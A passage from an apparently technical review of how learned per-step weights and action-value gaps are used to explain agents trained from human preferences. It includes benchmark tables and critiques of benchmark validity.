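The second lesson seems right, and a developer could act on it, for example by filtering out the flicker. The first may reflect a fault in the explanation rather than in the reward model. The smoothness term favors a gradual rise in weight, so it would blur the start of an event even if the reward model had located it perfectly. Retraining with λ2 set to zero would help show whether this term is the cause.

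### Returns after training on the learned rewards

A model that is easier to explain is of limited use if agents learn badly from it, so Zhang and Kashima trained agents on the rewards from their model and from two alternatives. These were the standard model of Christiano and colleagues, listed below as Bradley-Terry, and T-REX, which learns from a ranking of whole trajectories. The policy learner was the same for all three within each group of tasks. The figures are mean true returns over five runs, with standard errors.

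For the Atari games, the last column gives the standard scores for random play as listed in *Atari-5* (2022):

| Game | With weights | Bradley-Terry | T-REX | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,438 ± 797 | 4,681 ± 950 | 305 ± 129 | 364 |
| Enduro | 915 ± 167 | 628 ± 136 | 57 ± 32 | 0 |
| Hero | 4,398 ± 2,046 | 1,044 ± 543 | 770 ± 422 | 1,027 |
| Pong | −19.86 ± 0.71 | −19.89 ± 1.03 | −20.88 ± 0.04 | −20.71 |
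| Seaquest | 108 ± 49 | 156 ± 34 | 51 ± 26 | 68 |
| Alien | 164 ± 67 | 166 ± 33 | 317 ± 77 | 228 |
| Boxing | 21.1 ± 13.8 | −9.1 ± 4.5 | −8.3 ± 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Assault | 133 ± 57 | 84 ± 44 | 127 ± 89 | 222 |
| BattleZone | 4,727 ± 1,733 | 4,175 ± 859 | 4,195 ± 1,655 | 2,360 |

For the robots, the last column gives the average return of the recordings themselves. These figures come from *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023), which has none for Ant. The comparison is rough because D4RL exists in several versions.

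| Dataset | With weights | Bradley-Terry | T-REX | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,589 ± 127 | 1,730 ± 17 | 1,731 ± 41 | 1,422 |
| Hopper, expert | 3,604 ± 8 | 3,515 ± 38 | 3,578 ± 26 | 3,511 |
| Walker2d, medium | 3,404 ± 55 | 3,426 ± 60 | 3,271 ± 42 | 2,852 |
| Walker2d, expert | 4,964 ± 6 | 4,971 ± 8 | 3,978 ± 893 | 4,921 |
| Ant, medium | 3,111 ± 116 | 3,287 ± 112 | 3,441 ± 169 | – |
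| Ant, expert | 5,208 ± 104 | 4,952 ± 172 | 4,942 ± 155 | – |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 5,374 ± 29 | 5,124 ± 17 | 5,247 ± 11 | 4,770 |
| Halfcheetah, expert | 11,300 ± 148 | 11,252 ± 176 | 11,493 ± 21 | 10,656 |

Zhang and Kashima report that their model beats the Bradley-Terry model on nine datasets. By the means in their table, it does so on ten, including Halfcheetah expert, which they leave out. It beats both alternatives on nine.

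Neither count is strong evidence given the error bars. The gap to the Bradley-Terry model exceeds two combined standard errors only on Boxing, Hopper expert and Halfcheetah medium. The model with weights does better on all three, but with five runs per method, only the win on Halfcheetah medium is clear, with a gap of about seven standard errors. Some of the other wins matter little because both methods play badly. In Pong they differ by 0.03 points and both lose almost every rally, and in Assault both do worse than random play.

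The cases where the Bradley-Terry model is ahead are no clearer, since the gap is never much more than one combined standard error. The table therefore shows no obvious loss of performance from adding the weights, but the results are noisy enough that there could be a moderate one.

Zhang and Kashima name four datasets with larger gaps (Seaquest, Hopper medium, Walker2d expert and Ant medium) and suggest that their model may do worse when the true reward is dense. This is plausible in principle, because a running robot earns reward for its speed at every step, and a penalty that sets most weights to zero discards part of that reward. But the results in the table give the suggestion little support. The gap on Walker2d expert is only 7 points out of nearly 5,000. All eight robot datasets have dense rewards, and the model with weights has the higher mean on four of them and the lower mean on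 the other four. Its one clear win is also on a robot dataset.

### High returns from wrong rewards

The robot results face a more basic objection, which comes from Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They found that on many D4RL datasets an agent does about as well with a meaningless reward as with the true one. They replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average, and trained agents on the result. With a method called advantage-weighted regression, averaged over three runs, they got these returns:

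| Dataset | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Halfcheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Maze2D, medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

The reward makes a large difference in the maze task, where the recorded agent wandered between random destinations, but little difference for the two robots. If a reward of zero everywhere yields 95% of the return on Halfcheetah medium, a high return there is no evidence that a reward model has learned anything.

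Advantage-weighted regression trains a policy to repeat recorded actions and weights each action by exp(A/β), where A measures how much better than expected things went afterwards and β is a constant. If all rewards are zero, A is zero and every weight is exp(0) = 1, so the policy copies the recordings, which is behavioural cloning. A nonzero constant reward does carry a little information. When falling over ends a run early, for example, a positive constant gives longer runs a higher return and so favours staying upright.

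The two expert rows are weaker evidence than they look. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) gives reference scores for fully trained agents of about 3,234 on Hopper and 12,135 on Halfcheetah. On expert data, the agents in the table scored far below that even when trained with the true reward, so meaningless rewards could match it without producing a good agent.

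In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained around 16,000 agents with five algorithms, using rewards that were zero, random, or the true reward with its sign flipped. When trained on expert data with these wrong rewards, all five algorithms reached expert-level returns on Walker2d and Halfcheetah, and three did well on Hopper. Offline algorithms avoid actions whose consequences the data don't cover, which keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour. If that behaviour is good, the agent will be good too, largely regardless of the reward.

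Neither group tested behaviour-regularised actor-critic, the algorithm that Zhang and Kashima used for the robots. But it also ties the policy to the recorded behaviour, which Li and colleagues list among the causes of the effect. The returns are consistent with the effect, since the model with weights ends up within 3% of the recordings on the expert data for Hopper and Walker2d. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control, which Zhang and Kashima did not do. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), an early version of the work by Shin and colleagues, had raised the problem the year before Zhang and Kashima submitted their paper.

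Halfcheetah medium may be a partial exception. All its runs have the same length, so staying upright earns no hidden bonus, and Li and colleagues found that wrong rewards there mostly did no better than imitation. The model with weights scored about 13% above the recordings, so its reward probably helped.

Later work on preference-based training has moved away from D4RL. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and Gao and colleagues both cite the objection and use Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. Changing the benchmark isn't enough by itself, because the recordings matter too. Li and colleagues also saw good results from wrong rewards on Meta-World, with recordings made mostly from slightly disturbed expert behaviour. The two later papers use more varied recordings, saved while an agent was still learning, and with these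 the reward clearly matters. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, with 100 preference labels and the same policy learner, success at closing a box ranged from 0% to 47% depending on how they had learned the reward.

Zhang and Kashima's Atari recordings vary in the same way, so those games are the better test of their reward model. In some games, the choice of reward model greatly affected scores. In BeamRider, agents trained on T-REX rewards did no better than random play, while agents trained with the model with weights or the Bradley-Terry model scored more than ten times as high.

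## Weights from attention, expert examples and annotators

Zhang and Kashima learn their weights and rewards together from the same choices. Other researchers have taken a weight for each step from attention inside the reward model, from a model that predicts the next state, from an expert's recorded run, or from annotators who mark the steps that led to their choice. Nearly all of them wanted to train better agents from fewer labels, and tested whether they had. If they checked the weights as explanations at all, they did so only by looking at examples.

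### Attention inside the reward model

The standard reward model scores each step by itself and counts all steps equally. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) doubt that people judge clips this way, since an early event can affect how a viewer rates later ones, and a few moments may dominate the overall judgment. Their reward model is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. For each step t in a 100-step segment, it outputs a reward r_t, which depends on that step and the ones before it, and a weight w_t, which depends on the whole segment.

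The weights come from a final attention layer. This layer gives every step a query vector q and a key vector k, and the inner product q_i·k_t measures how strongly step i draws on step t. A softmax, which exponentiates these numbers and divides each by their sum, turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. The weight of a step is its average share over all H steps:

w_t = (1/H) Σ_i [exp(q_i·k_t) / Σ_u exp(q_i·k_u)]

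The weighted sum Σ w_t r_t then replaces the plain sum of rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Because the weights add up to 1, training can't shrink them all together, as it can in Zhang and Kashima's model. But the fixed total means the weights only rank steps within one segment. The average weight in a 100-step segment is 0.01 whether the robot escapes from a trap or stands still throughout, so the highest-weighted step in a dull segment can have a larger weight than a decisive step in an eventful one.

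Kim and colleagues also train the policy on the reward r_t alone, leaving the use of the weights in training for future work. A heavily weighted step mattered to the predicted preference, but its reward may have been unremarkable. The weights might therefore explain a predicted preference, but they don't reliably show why the agent acted as it did.

The evidence that these weights mark decisive events consists of two plotted segments and some videos. The plots come from AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. In a successful segment, the weight spikes where the robot turns right towards the goal, and in a failed one, it spikes where the robot flips over. Kim and colleagues labelled the clips and judged the spikes themselves, and they don't count how often spikes fall on moments when nothing happens. *PrefMMT* (2024), which uses separate attention for states and actions,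 also describes its weights as meaningful after an inspection of successful and failed runs in two tasks.

Agents did learn well from the new rewards. On AntMaze with human labels, they averaged 49 on a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert scores 100, against 20 with the standard model. Agents trained with a different network that had a memory but equal weights averaged 24. Because that network differs from the new one in more than its weighting, the comparison can't show that the weights made the difference.

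Later results with crowdsourced labels are less clear. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) used the same policy learner, and the transformer scored lower than the standard model on walking robots (69 against 73), matched it on AntMaze, and scored higher on robot-hand tasks (54 against 49). With two other policy learners, the transformer's average score was higher on all three groups of tasks.

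### Attention in a model of the environment

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, assume that people judge a clip by the steps that sum up what happened, and that these are also the steps that best predict what comes next. So they train a world model, a transformer that predicts the next state from the states and actions so far. It learns from the agent's own experience, without preference labels.

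At the end of a segment, they read off how much attention the world model pays to each earlier state and action, and average over its L layers:

α_t = (1/L) Σ_l (attention to state t + attention to action t in layer l)

They then add up the reward model's predicted rewards for the segment to get a total, G, and give each step a target of α_t × G. An extra loss term penalises the squared difference between each predicted reward and its target.

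This raised success on a set of robot-arm tasks from 0.56 to 0.66, averaged over training and measured relative to an agent that had the true reward. Verma and Metcalf also ran a control in which every step got an equal share of G. It did about as well as no redistribution, so it matters where the attention falls. But the labels came from a program that applied the true reward, so the control doesn't show that the attention matches what people notice.

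There are good reasons to expect the world model's weights to differ from what matters to raters. If one rater wants the robot to open a door and another wants it to leave the door alone, the world model produces the same weights for both. A decisive event can also predict very little, as when arriving at G in the maze ends the run and leaves no later state to predict. A change that affects everything afterwards may not interest the rater. And in a simulator whose state lists all positions and speeds, the latest state and action are enough to predict the next state, so the network doesn't need to attend to earlier steps, and any attention it gives them may reflect how it happened to train. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that their method assumes the states important to people are also the ones the world model weights heavily, and they leave the comparison to future work.

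Redistributing the total reward by attention weight also distorts the rewards for individual steps. Suppose the predicted rewards for three steps are 1, −1 and 2, and the attention weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The total is 2, so the targets are 0.4, 1.2 and 0.4. If the middle step is a stumble that every viewer noticed, it should have a high weight, but its target is now the largest reward in the segment instead of a penalty. Attention weights can't be negative, so all targets have the same sign as the total, and the preference loss has to counteract this distortion.

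When Verma and Metcalf made the extra loss very large, the agent learned nothing. They take this as a sign that the targets are not specific to the task. But a reward of zero everywhere satisfies the extra loss perfectly, so training would probably have failed even with weights that matched human judgement exactly.

They examined the weights directly for a few manoeuvres. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the world model attended to the point where the character jumps from a platform towards a rope. They report a "significant overlap" between states important for prediction and those important for the task, but give no figure.

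### Distance from an expert's run

Gao and colleagues take their weights from outside the preference data. For each transition in a segment, they find the nearest transition in an expert demonstration and record the distance d_t. A softmax turns the distances into weights:

w_t = exp(−d_t/τ) / Σ_u exp(−d_u/τ)

The constant τ is the temperature. A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on the step most like the expert's, and a high one makes the weights almost equal. The segment's score is again Σ w_t r_t.

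Take the maze again. Suppose the expert ran A→B→C→F→G, and the segment to be weighted is B→C→D→E, which ends in the dead end. B→C matches the expert exactly. If the other two steps are at distances 1 and 2, the weights are:

| Temperature | B→C | C→D | D→E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.7 | 0.771 | 0.185 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| Infinite | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

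The wrong turn at C made the agent miss the goal, yet most of the weight goes to the harmless step before it. In the successful segment B→C→F→G, every step matches the expert, so each gets a third of the weight, and the weights don't distinguish the junction from the corridor. If used to choose which states to explain, these weights would favor steps that resemble the expert's and miss the mistakes.

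The weights can even change a reward in the wrong direction. In the standard model, B→C cancels out because it occurs in both segments. With a temperature of 0.7, its weight is 0.333 in the good segment and 0.771 in the bad one, so training on a person's preference for the good segment lowers the reward of B→C, even though the expert took that step. Other comparisons may offset this.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on Meta-World with a single demonstration, and it trained much better agents than the alternatives. Each cell gives the success rate in percent with 100 and then 200 preference labels, averaged over five runs. The "Listwise" method learns rewards from rankings of several segments.

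| Task | Standard model | Preference Transformer | Listwise | Expert-distance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplug a peg | 33 / 28 | 32 / 32 | 35 / 40 | 45 / 63 |
| Close a box | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 17 / 26 | 47 / 41 |
| Sweep | 40 / 23 | 0 / 0 | 46 / 28 | 50 / 75 |
| Sweep into a hole | 32 / 25 | 46 / 54 | 55 / 56 | 58 / 64 |
| Pull a handle | 30 / 27 | 22 / 25 | 61 / 65 | 53 / 59 |
| Turn a dial | 34 / 44 | 26 / 43 | 45 / 50 | 46 / 48 |
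| Open a drawer | 92 / 95 | 72 / 83 | 80 / 90 | 99 / 100 |
| Pull a lever | 98 / 95 | 76 / 73 | 95 / 93 | 98 / 98 |
| Mean | 45 / 42 | 34 / 39 | 54 / 56 | 62 / 69 |

Standard deviations of 10 to 15 points are common, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a difference. The comparison is also uneven, because the other three methods had no demonstration. But the demonstration alone doesn't explain the gain, since copying it succeeded less than 30% of the time on six of the tasks, and D-REX, which uses demonstrations to generate extra comparisons, averaged 47% and 45%. With 200 labels from human annotators, the weighted method closed the box in 56% of attempts and swept into the hole in 70%, compared with 19% and 39% for the Preference Transformer.

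Gao and colleagues also tried their weights in Verma and Metcalf's redistribution loss. On three tasks with 200 labels, success rates fell from 48–75% to 33–38%. They suspect that the two losses conflict, as the stumble example would suggest.

Success was highest at a temperature of 0.7 and lower with equal weights. A stricter control would shuffle the same weights among the steps. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this with step scores in language-model agents trained without preferences, and success fell from 97% to 89%. In that system, at least, the scores were attached to the right steps more often than they would be by chance.

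### Marks from annotators

The most direct way to find out which steps decided a choice is to ask the person who made it. In *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024), a rater picks the better segment and marks the steps in both segments that mattered. Marked steps get a 1 and the rest get a 0.

The marks don't multiply the rewards. They enter training through the reward model's saliency:

1. For each step, the system computes the gradient of the predicted reward with respect to every number in the state and action, averaged over 16 slightly disturbed copies.
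2. It adds up the absolute values to get one saliency score per step, ξ_t.
3. The logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−ξ_t)) turns the score into a predicted probability that the rater marked the step.
4. A cross-entropy loss compares these probabilities with the actual marks. Training adds it to the usual preference loss, together with a penalty that keeps the saliency scores sparse.

Since ξ_t is never negative, the predicted probability of a mark never falls below 0.5, even for a step with zero saliency. This is a minor flaw, because the loss still pushes down the saliency of unmarked steps. A larger problem is that saliency measures how much the reward would change if the step were slightly different, not the reward itself. Training makes the reward sensitive to small changes in marked steps, but a marked step can still have a reward near zero.

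Karalus used no human participants and generated the preferences from the true rewards of three simulated robots. The marks came from a saliency method applied to an already trained policy, so they show the steps whose inputs influenced that policy's actions. A person might mark quite different steps. With error-free simulated raters, the agents learned faster on average on all three robots, but the result was conclusive only for Hopper.

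The baseline had neither the marks nor the sparsity penalty, so some of the gain could come from the penalty. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) suggests this is a real possibility. They collected 350 human comparisons with tags such as "shorter path", which apply to a whole clip. In one setting, adding the tags raised a navigating robot's success rate from 67% to 73%, while a plain penalty on large or jumpy rewards raised it to 75%.

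Yuan and colleagues have annotators mark key steps, such as picking up a key, and train a network to predict them. The predicted steps serve as subgoals for the policy. This raised the average score from 60 to 132 in one maze task and from 97 to 151 in another, though over only three runs, with widely varying scores. The marks evidently contain useful information, but using them as subgoals bypasses the reward model and so doesn't explain it.

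Eye movements could supply marks without extra questions for annotators, but they are expensive to record. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model for text that uses predicted gaze instead.

### When the reason lies in an earlier step

Choosing which states to explain is harder when the reward depends on history, because the step that earns the reward may not be the step that explains it. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) studies such rewards. In multiple-instance learning, each label applies to a whole bag of items, and the model must infer what each item contributed. Here the bag is a trajectory and the label is its total return, supplied by a program, so the method does not learn from preferences. A recurrent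 network carries a hidden state from step to step and outputs a reward at each step.

In one task from Early and colleagues, an agent earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key, and collecting the key earns nothing. A rule that selects the largest reward would show the treasure and miss the key. In the best model, the hidden states before and after the pickup form separate groups, so selecting the steps where the hidden state jumps would find the key. Early and colleagues did not propose this rule. They examined plots of the hidden states and runs they had designed by hand, using their best trained model for each task.

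They also knew the true reward of every step, so they could check the predicted step rewards directly. On the key task, the version with the lowest error on whole returns had learned only to predict totals, and its step rewards were the differences between successive predictions. Its average error on single steps was 0.010, about the same as that of a model without memory (0.011) and ten times that of the best version (0.001).

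### Flat rewards and disputed weights

Kim and colleagues believe the Preference Transformer's attention weights capture the events critical to a human decision. Gao and colleagues, who looked at different things, consider the weights hard to interpret.

Besides the nearly flat curves from the box-closing task, Gao and colleagues compared the distributions of rewards in the peg task. On a scale from 0 to 1, more than 40% of the true rewards are below 0.05, while most of the standard model's rewards are around 0.4 to 0.5. The KL divergence between the true and predicted rewards, which is zero when the two distributions are identical, was 4.46 for the standard model and 0.48 with expert-distance weights. This is good evidence that the standard model compressed its rewards, but little evidence about credit assignment, since shuffling the rewards among the steps would leave both divergences unchanged.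 The plotted curves show which steps receive the rewards, but only for a few segments.

Learned rewards are not always flat. Yuan and colleagues found that they closely tracked hand-written rewards on four walking-robot tasks. *PRIMT* (2025) found that another system's step rewards were noisy or highly variable, although they may still have captured preferences between whole trajectories. Replacing the network is not certain to help. With 500 labels, Taranovic and colleagues got 67% success with a simple network and 63% with a transformer when they updated step by step, and 78% with both when they updated on whole segments. Their transformer had no preference attention layer, so these results are not evidence against that layer's weights.

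Gao and colleagues plotted the Preference Transformer's reward r_t and found that it varied more than the standard model's but was still far from the true reward. They did not plot the weights w_t, but argued against them on the grounds that people label only whole segments, so nothing ties a weight to a particular step. This argument is sound but limited, and the spikes in two segments don't refute it. The spikes show that the weights can coincide with events a viewer would pick, but not how reliably they do so.

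The true reward can be the wrong standard for judging the weights. Kim and colleagues found that people often disagreed with a program that chose by true reward. In one pair, the program chose a robot that was closer to the goal but had flipped over, and the person chose the other. A model that put its weight on the flip would seem wrong when judged by the true reward, even though the rater would agree with it. One way to test the weights would be to generate labels from a rule in which a single known event decides every choice, then count how often the largest weight falls on that event.

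## Selecting states where the choice of action matters

The weights discussed so far come from a reward model or its training data. Another way to pick states is to estimate how the outcome would have changed if the agent had acted differently. A state is worth showing if one action wins and another loses, but it probably needs no explanation if every action leads to much the same return. The studies in this section used hand-written rewards or checkable answers, not rewards learned from preferences, but their ways of scoring states work for any agent with action values.

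### Several scores and how they disagree

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score a state by the gap between its best and worst action values:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

They borrowed this score from research on agents that teach other agents, where it helps to decide when advice is worth giving. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if acting randomly there would be much worse than acting optimally. They subtract the average over all n actions and compare the result with a threshold t:

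max Q(s,a) − (1/n) Σ Q(s,a) > t

A third version subtracts the second-best value. *I Don't Think So* (2021) and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) both use it.

Here are the three scores for the maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching G and counting only moves that lead to another square:

| Square | Action values | Best − worst | Best − average | Best − second best |
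|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | east 0.81, west 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| C | east 0.90, west 0.73, north 0 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| F | east 1.00, west 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The junction at C ranks first by the gap between the best action and the worst or average one, because going north forfeits the goal. It ranks below F when the best action is compared with the second-best, because going west from C wastes only two steps. D has no gap because it allows only one move. After the agent goes through the one-way door, its actions make no difference.

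The gap to the worst action and the gap to the average can also disagree with each other. Suppose one state has action values of (10, 10, 10, −20) and another has (10, −10, −10, −10):

| Score | (10, 10, 10, −20) | (10, −10, −10, −10) |
|---|---|---|
| Best − worst | 30 | 20 |
| Best − average | 7.5 | 15 |
| Best − second best | 0 | 20 |
| Policy entropy (low means critical) | 1.10 | 0.00 |

An agent choosing at random would avoid the one bad action in the left-hand state three times out of four, but would pick the one action that works in the right-hand state only one time in four. Someone worried about serious mistakes would want to see the left-hand state, while someone checking whether the agent has learned a skill would want to see the right-hand one.

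Each gap also has a weakness. Amir and Amir concede that theirs may make little sense when there are many possible actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one. Huang and colleagues, for example, divided a simulated car's steering range into 200 actions, and some steering angle would probably cause trouble in almost any traffic. The gap to the average depends on how the actions are counted. Values of (10, −10) give a score of 10, but listing the bad action three times raises it to 15. The gap to the second-best action is zero whenever two actions tie for best, even if all the others are fatal. Amir and Amir suggest the variance of the action values as a refinement, but it ranks this pair of states the same way as their original score does (169 against 75).

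Entropy, in the last row of the table, can be computed without action values. It measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and ln 4, or about 1.39, if it chooses evenly among four. Huang and colleagues treat a state as critical if the policy has low entropy there. This requires an agent trained to act as randomly as it can without giving up much reward, because ordinary training may produce a policy that is nearly deterministic everywhere, which would make every state look critical. Ideally, the trained agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where α sets how strongly training favors randomness (the table uses α = 1).

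Huang and colleagues still found action values more reliable than entropy, because a policy can gain entropy without behaving differently. For example, if a simulator clips steering commands at a maximum, the policy can spread its choices over commands beyond the limit, which all have the same effect.

### From scores to clips

A list of the highest-scoring states would make a poor summary. Neighbouring states tend to have similar scores, and a single frame shows little of what the agent is doing. Amir and Amir's algorithm therefore collects short clips while the agent plays. In their experiments with Ms. Pac-Man, the budget was five clips of 40 states each, chosen from 50 simulated games. At every step of a game, the algorithm does the following:

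1. It adds the current state and action to a running record, and drops the oldest entry if the record already holds 40.
2. It computes the state's score from the agent's own action values.
3. If it picked a state exactly ten steps ago, it saves the running record as that state's clip. The clip contains 29 states before the picked one and ten after it.
4. If it has not picked a state within the last 49 steps, it considers the current one. The state gets in if the summary has a free place or if its score beats the lowest score in the summary, in which case the lowest-scoring clip drops out.

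The spacing in the fourth step keeps clips from overlapping, but it can also exclude important states, a problem Amir and Amir don't discuss. The algorithm always adds the first state, because the summary is empty, and then can't add any of the next 49, however high they score. Later, a state that barely beats the lowest score in the summary can exclude a much more important one 20 steps after it. The five clips therefore may not include the five highest-scoring states. This probably matters little over 50 games, since similar situations recur, but the summary could miss an event that happens only once. Amir and Amir built the summary during play to save time and memory, and they say the algorithm would be easy to run offline. An offline version could score every state before choosing any.

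### Keeping the clips different

The highest-scoring states may all show the same situation, such as Pac-Man about to run into a ghost. In the fourth step, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead compares the new state's score with that of the most similar state in the summary, and replaces that state's clip if the new score is higher. To measure how similar two states are, Amir and Amir suggest the Euclidean distance between their lists of features.

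Suppose the summary has room for three states and contains two ghost encounters, scoring 30 and 28, and a power pellet, scoring 12. A third ghost encounter then scores 29. The original algorithm drops the pellet because it has the lowest score. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV keeps the pellet because it compares the new encounter with the old one it most resembles, and replaces that one only if it has the lower score of 28.

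The drawback is that weak clips can survive. A dull state from the opening of the first game stays until a higher-scoring state appears that is more similar to it than to any other state in the summary. The variant also does nothing about two similar states that were both added before the summary was full.

Huang and colleagues reduce repetition after scoring the states. They run the agent for 10,000 steps, keep the 10% of states with the highest scores, and sort those 1,000 states into ten clusters with k-means++, a standard algorithm for grouping nearby points. They then show the highest-scoring state from each cluster. Filtering before clustering guarantees that all ten states score highly, but it excludes any kind of situation that never reaches the top 10%. If the top 10% consists entirely of emergency manoeuvres, for example, all ten clusters will contain only emergency manoeuvres.

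The clustering uses the output of the policy network's last hidden layer, so states count as similar if the network represents them similarly. This means nobody has to design a distance measure, but it could hide the confusions a viewer would want to see. If the network represents an empty crosswalk and one with a pedestrian in almost the same way, both will probably end up in the same cluster and the viewer will see at most one of them.

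Both methods were still in use in 2025. *From Actions to Words* (2025) used HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in its user study. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) describes labelling a state critical when the gap between the policy network's highest and lowest outputs exceeds a threshold.

### Why shaping leaves the gaps unchanged

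For an agent trained from preferences, action gaps have one clear advantage over rewards, which is that potential shaping doesn't change them. Shaping can change which transition has the largest reward, and comparisons of complete runs cannot rule it out.

To see why, take a run that starts in state s₀ with some action a and continues through s₁, s₂ and so on. With a discount factor of γ, the extra rewards, each γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), add up to

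[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) cancels against −γΦ(s₁) in the next bracket, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the one after, and so on. If Φ is zero wherever a run can end, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The new action values are therefore

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

Φ(s) does not depend on the action, so subtracting it changes every action value in the state by the same amount. The differences between the values stay the same, and so do all three gaps and the variance. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) makes the related point that adding a constant to all the action values in a state has no effect on a policy whose probabilities depend only on their differences. The entropy score of such a policy therefore doesn't change either.

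The maze illustrates this cancellation. If Φ is again 1.5 at F and zero elsewhere, but the discount factor is now 0.9, the reward for C→F rises from 0 to 1.35 and the reward for F→G falls from 1 to −0.5. Reaching the goal now appears to be penalized. But going east from C is still worth 1.35 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.9, and going north is still worth 0. At F, the two action values drop to −0.5 and −0.69, but they are still 0.19 apart.

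The same derivation helps when a reward model has learned how good each decision was rather than the reward. If Φ(s) is the value of s under the best policy, the shaped reward equals how good the decision was, which is 0 for the best move and −0.9 for going north at C. Someone who mistakes these numbers for rewards and uses them to compute action values for the best policy will still get the correct gaps between action values.

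This protection holds only if the shaping term uses the same discount factor as the agent, as *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) notes. Other changes to the reward can alter the gaps, including a constant added to every step if runs vary in length. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) restates a 1999 theorem that potential shaping is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Doubling every reward preserves the ranking but doubles the gaps, so a threshold like Huang and colleagues' t has no fixed meaning for a learned reward. The derivation also assumes exact action values, and a network trained on the shaped reward may make different errors.

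### When the agent's own values are wrong

The main weakness of these scores is that the action values come from the agent under examination. An agent trained on a faulty reward will rank states according to that fault. The following table gives best-minus-worst scores in the maze for three reward models, assuming that the agent learns each reward perfectly:

| Reward of 1 for reaching | B | C | F |
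|---|---|---|---|
| The goal, G | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| The dead end, E | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Either one | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

In the second row, the top state is F. A viewer would see the agent standing next to the goal and walking away from it, and would almost certainly notice the fault. The third row is more worrying because the fault keeps the junction, the only state that would have exposed it, out of the summary. Both routes earn the same reward, so the junction no longer stands out, and the top state shows the agent stepping correctly into the goal.

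*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a Pac-Man example in which the ranking of states depends on the reward. The policy was meant to eat the ordinary food and avoid the ghost, and the reward included a penalty for eating a pill. The states selected by the best-minus-worst score had Pac-Man right beside a pill, where there was a large difference between eating it and moving away. Without the penalty, these states might have ranked quite differently.

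Poor training can distort the ranking even when the reward is right. Amir and Amir warn that a weak agent may fail to recognise the states people would consider important. This is a problem because the method is meant to show what an agent can't do.

Huang and colleagues see the dependence on the agent as an advantage because they want to show people what the policy treats as critical, including its mistakes. If a self-driving car's critical states include stopping at an empty crosswalk, a prospective passenger can see that the car has misunderstood something and decline to ride in it. The passenger can do the same if the car does the wrong thing in a state that really is critical. Huang and colleagues also have a hunch, which they leave open, that a policy with strange critical states will fail outside its training conditions even if it performs well within them.

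This answer works for the second row of the table but not for the third. To notice a missing state, a viewer has to work out from a few examples what else the policy would treat as critical. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this burden, and in their study of the game Pong, leaving out a critical state did not reduce the trust people reported.

They argue that a person who has seen the robot's critical states knows to take over when a situation is critical to the person but not to the robot. This would follow if people saw every critical state, but they see only ten of the 1,000 states in the top 10%. A situation missing from those ten may not be critical to the robot, or it may have been left out because another state in its cluster scored higher.

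An outside source of values would help. Amir and Amir propose combining scores from several agents. *I Don't Think So* instead selects states in which two agents would act differently, and uses action gaps as its baseline. If one agent goes north at the junction and the other goes east, this rule would show C even if neither agent's action values made it look important. But the rule needs a second agent that doesn't share the fault.

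### Resampling the actions of language-model agents

An agent built on a language model acts by writing text, so nobody can list all its possible actions and compare their values. *CARL* (December 2025) instead measures criticality by sampling. It takes a state from a run, has the model write several alternative actions, and completes the run from each one using the most likely text at every later step. The state's criticality is the standard deviation of the final rewards. Because the later steps are not sampled at random, the spread comes from the choice at that state.

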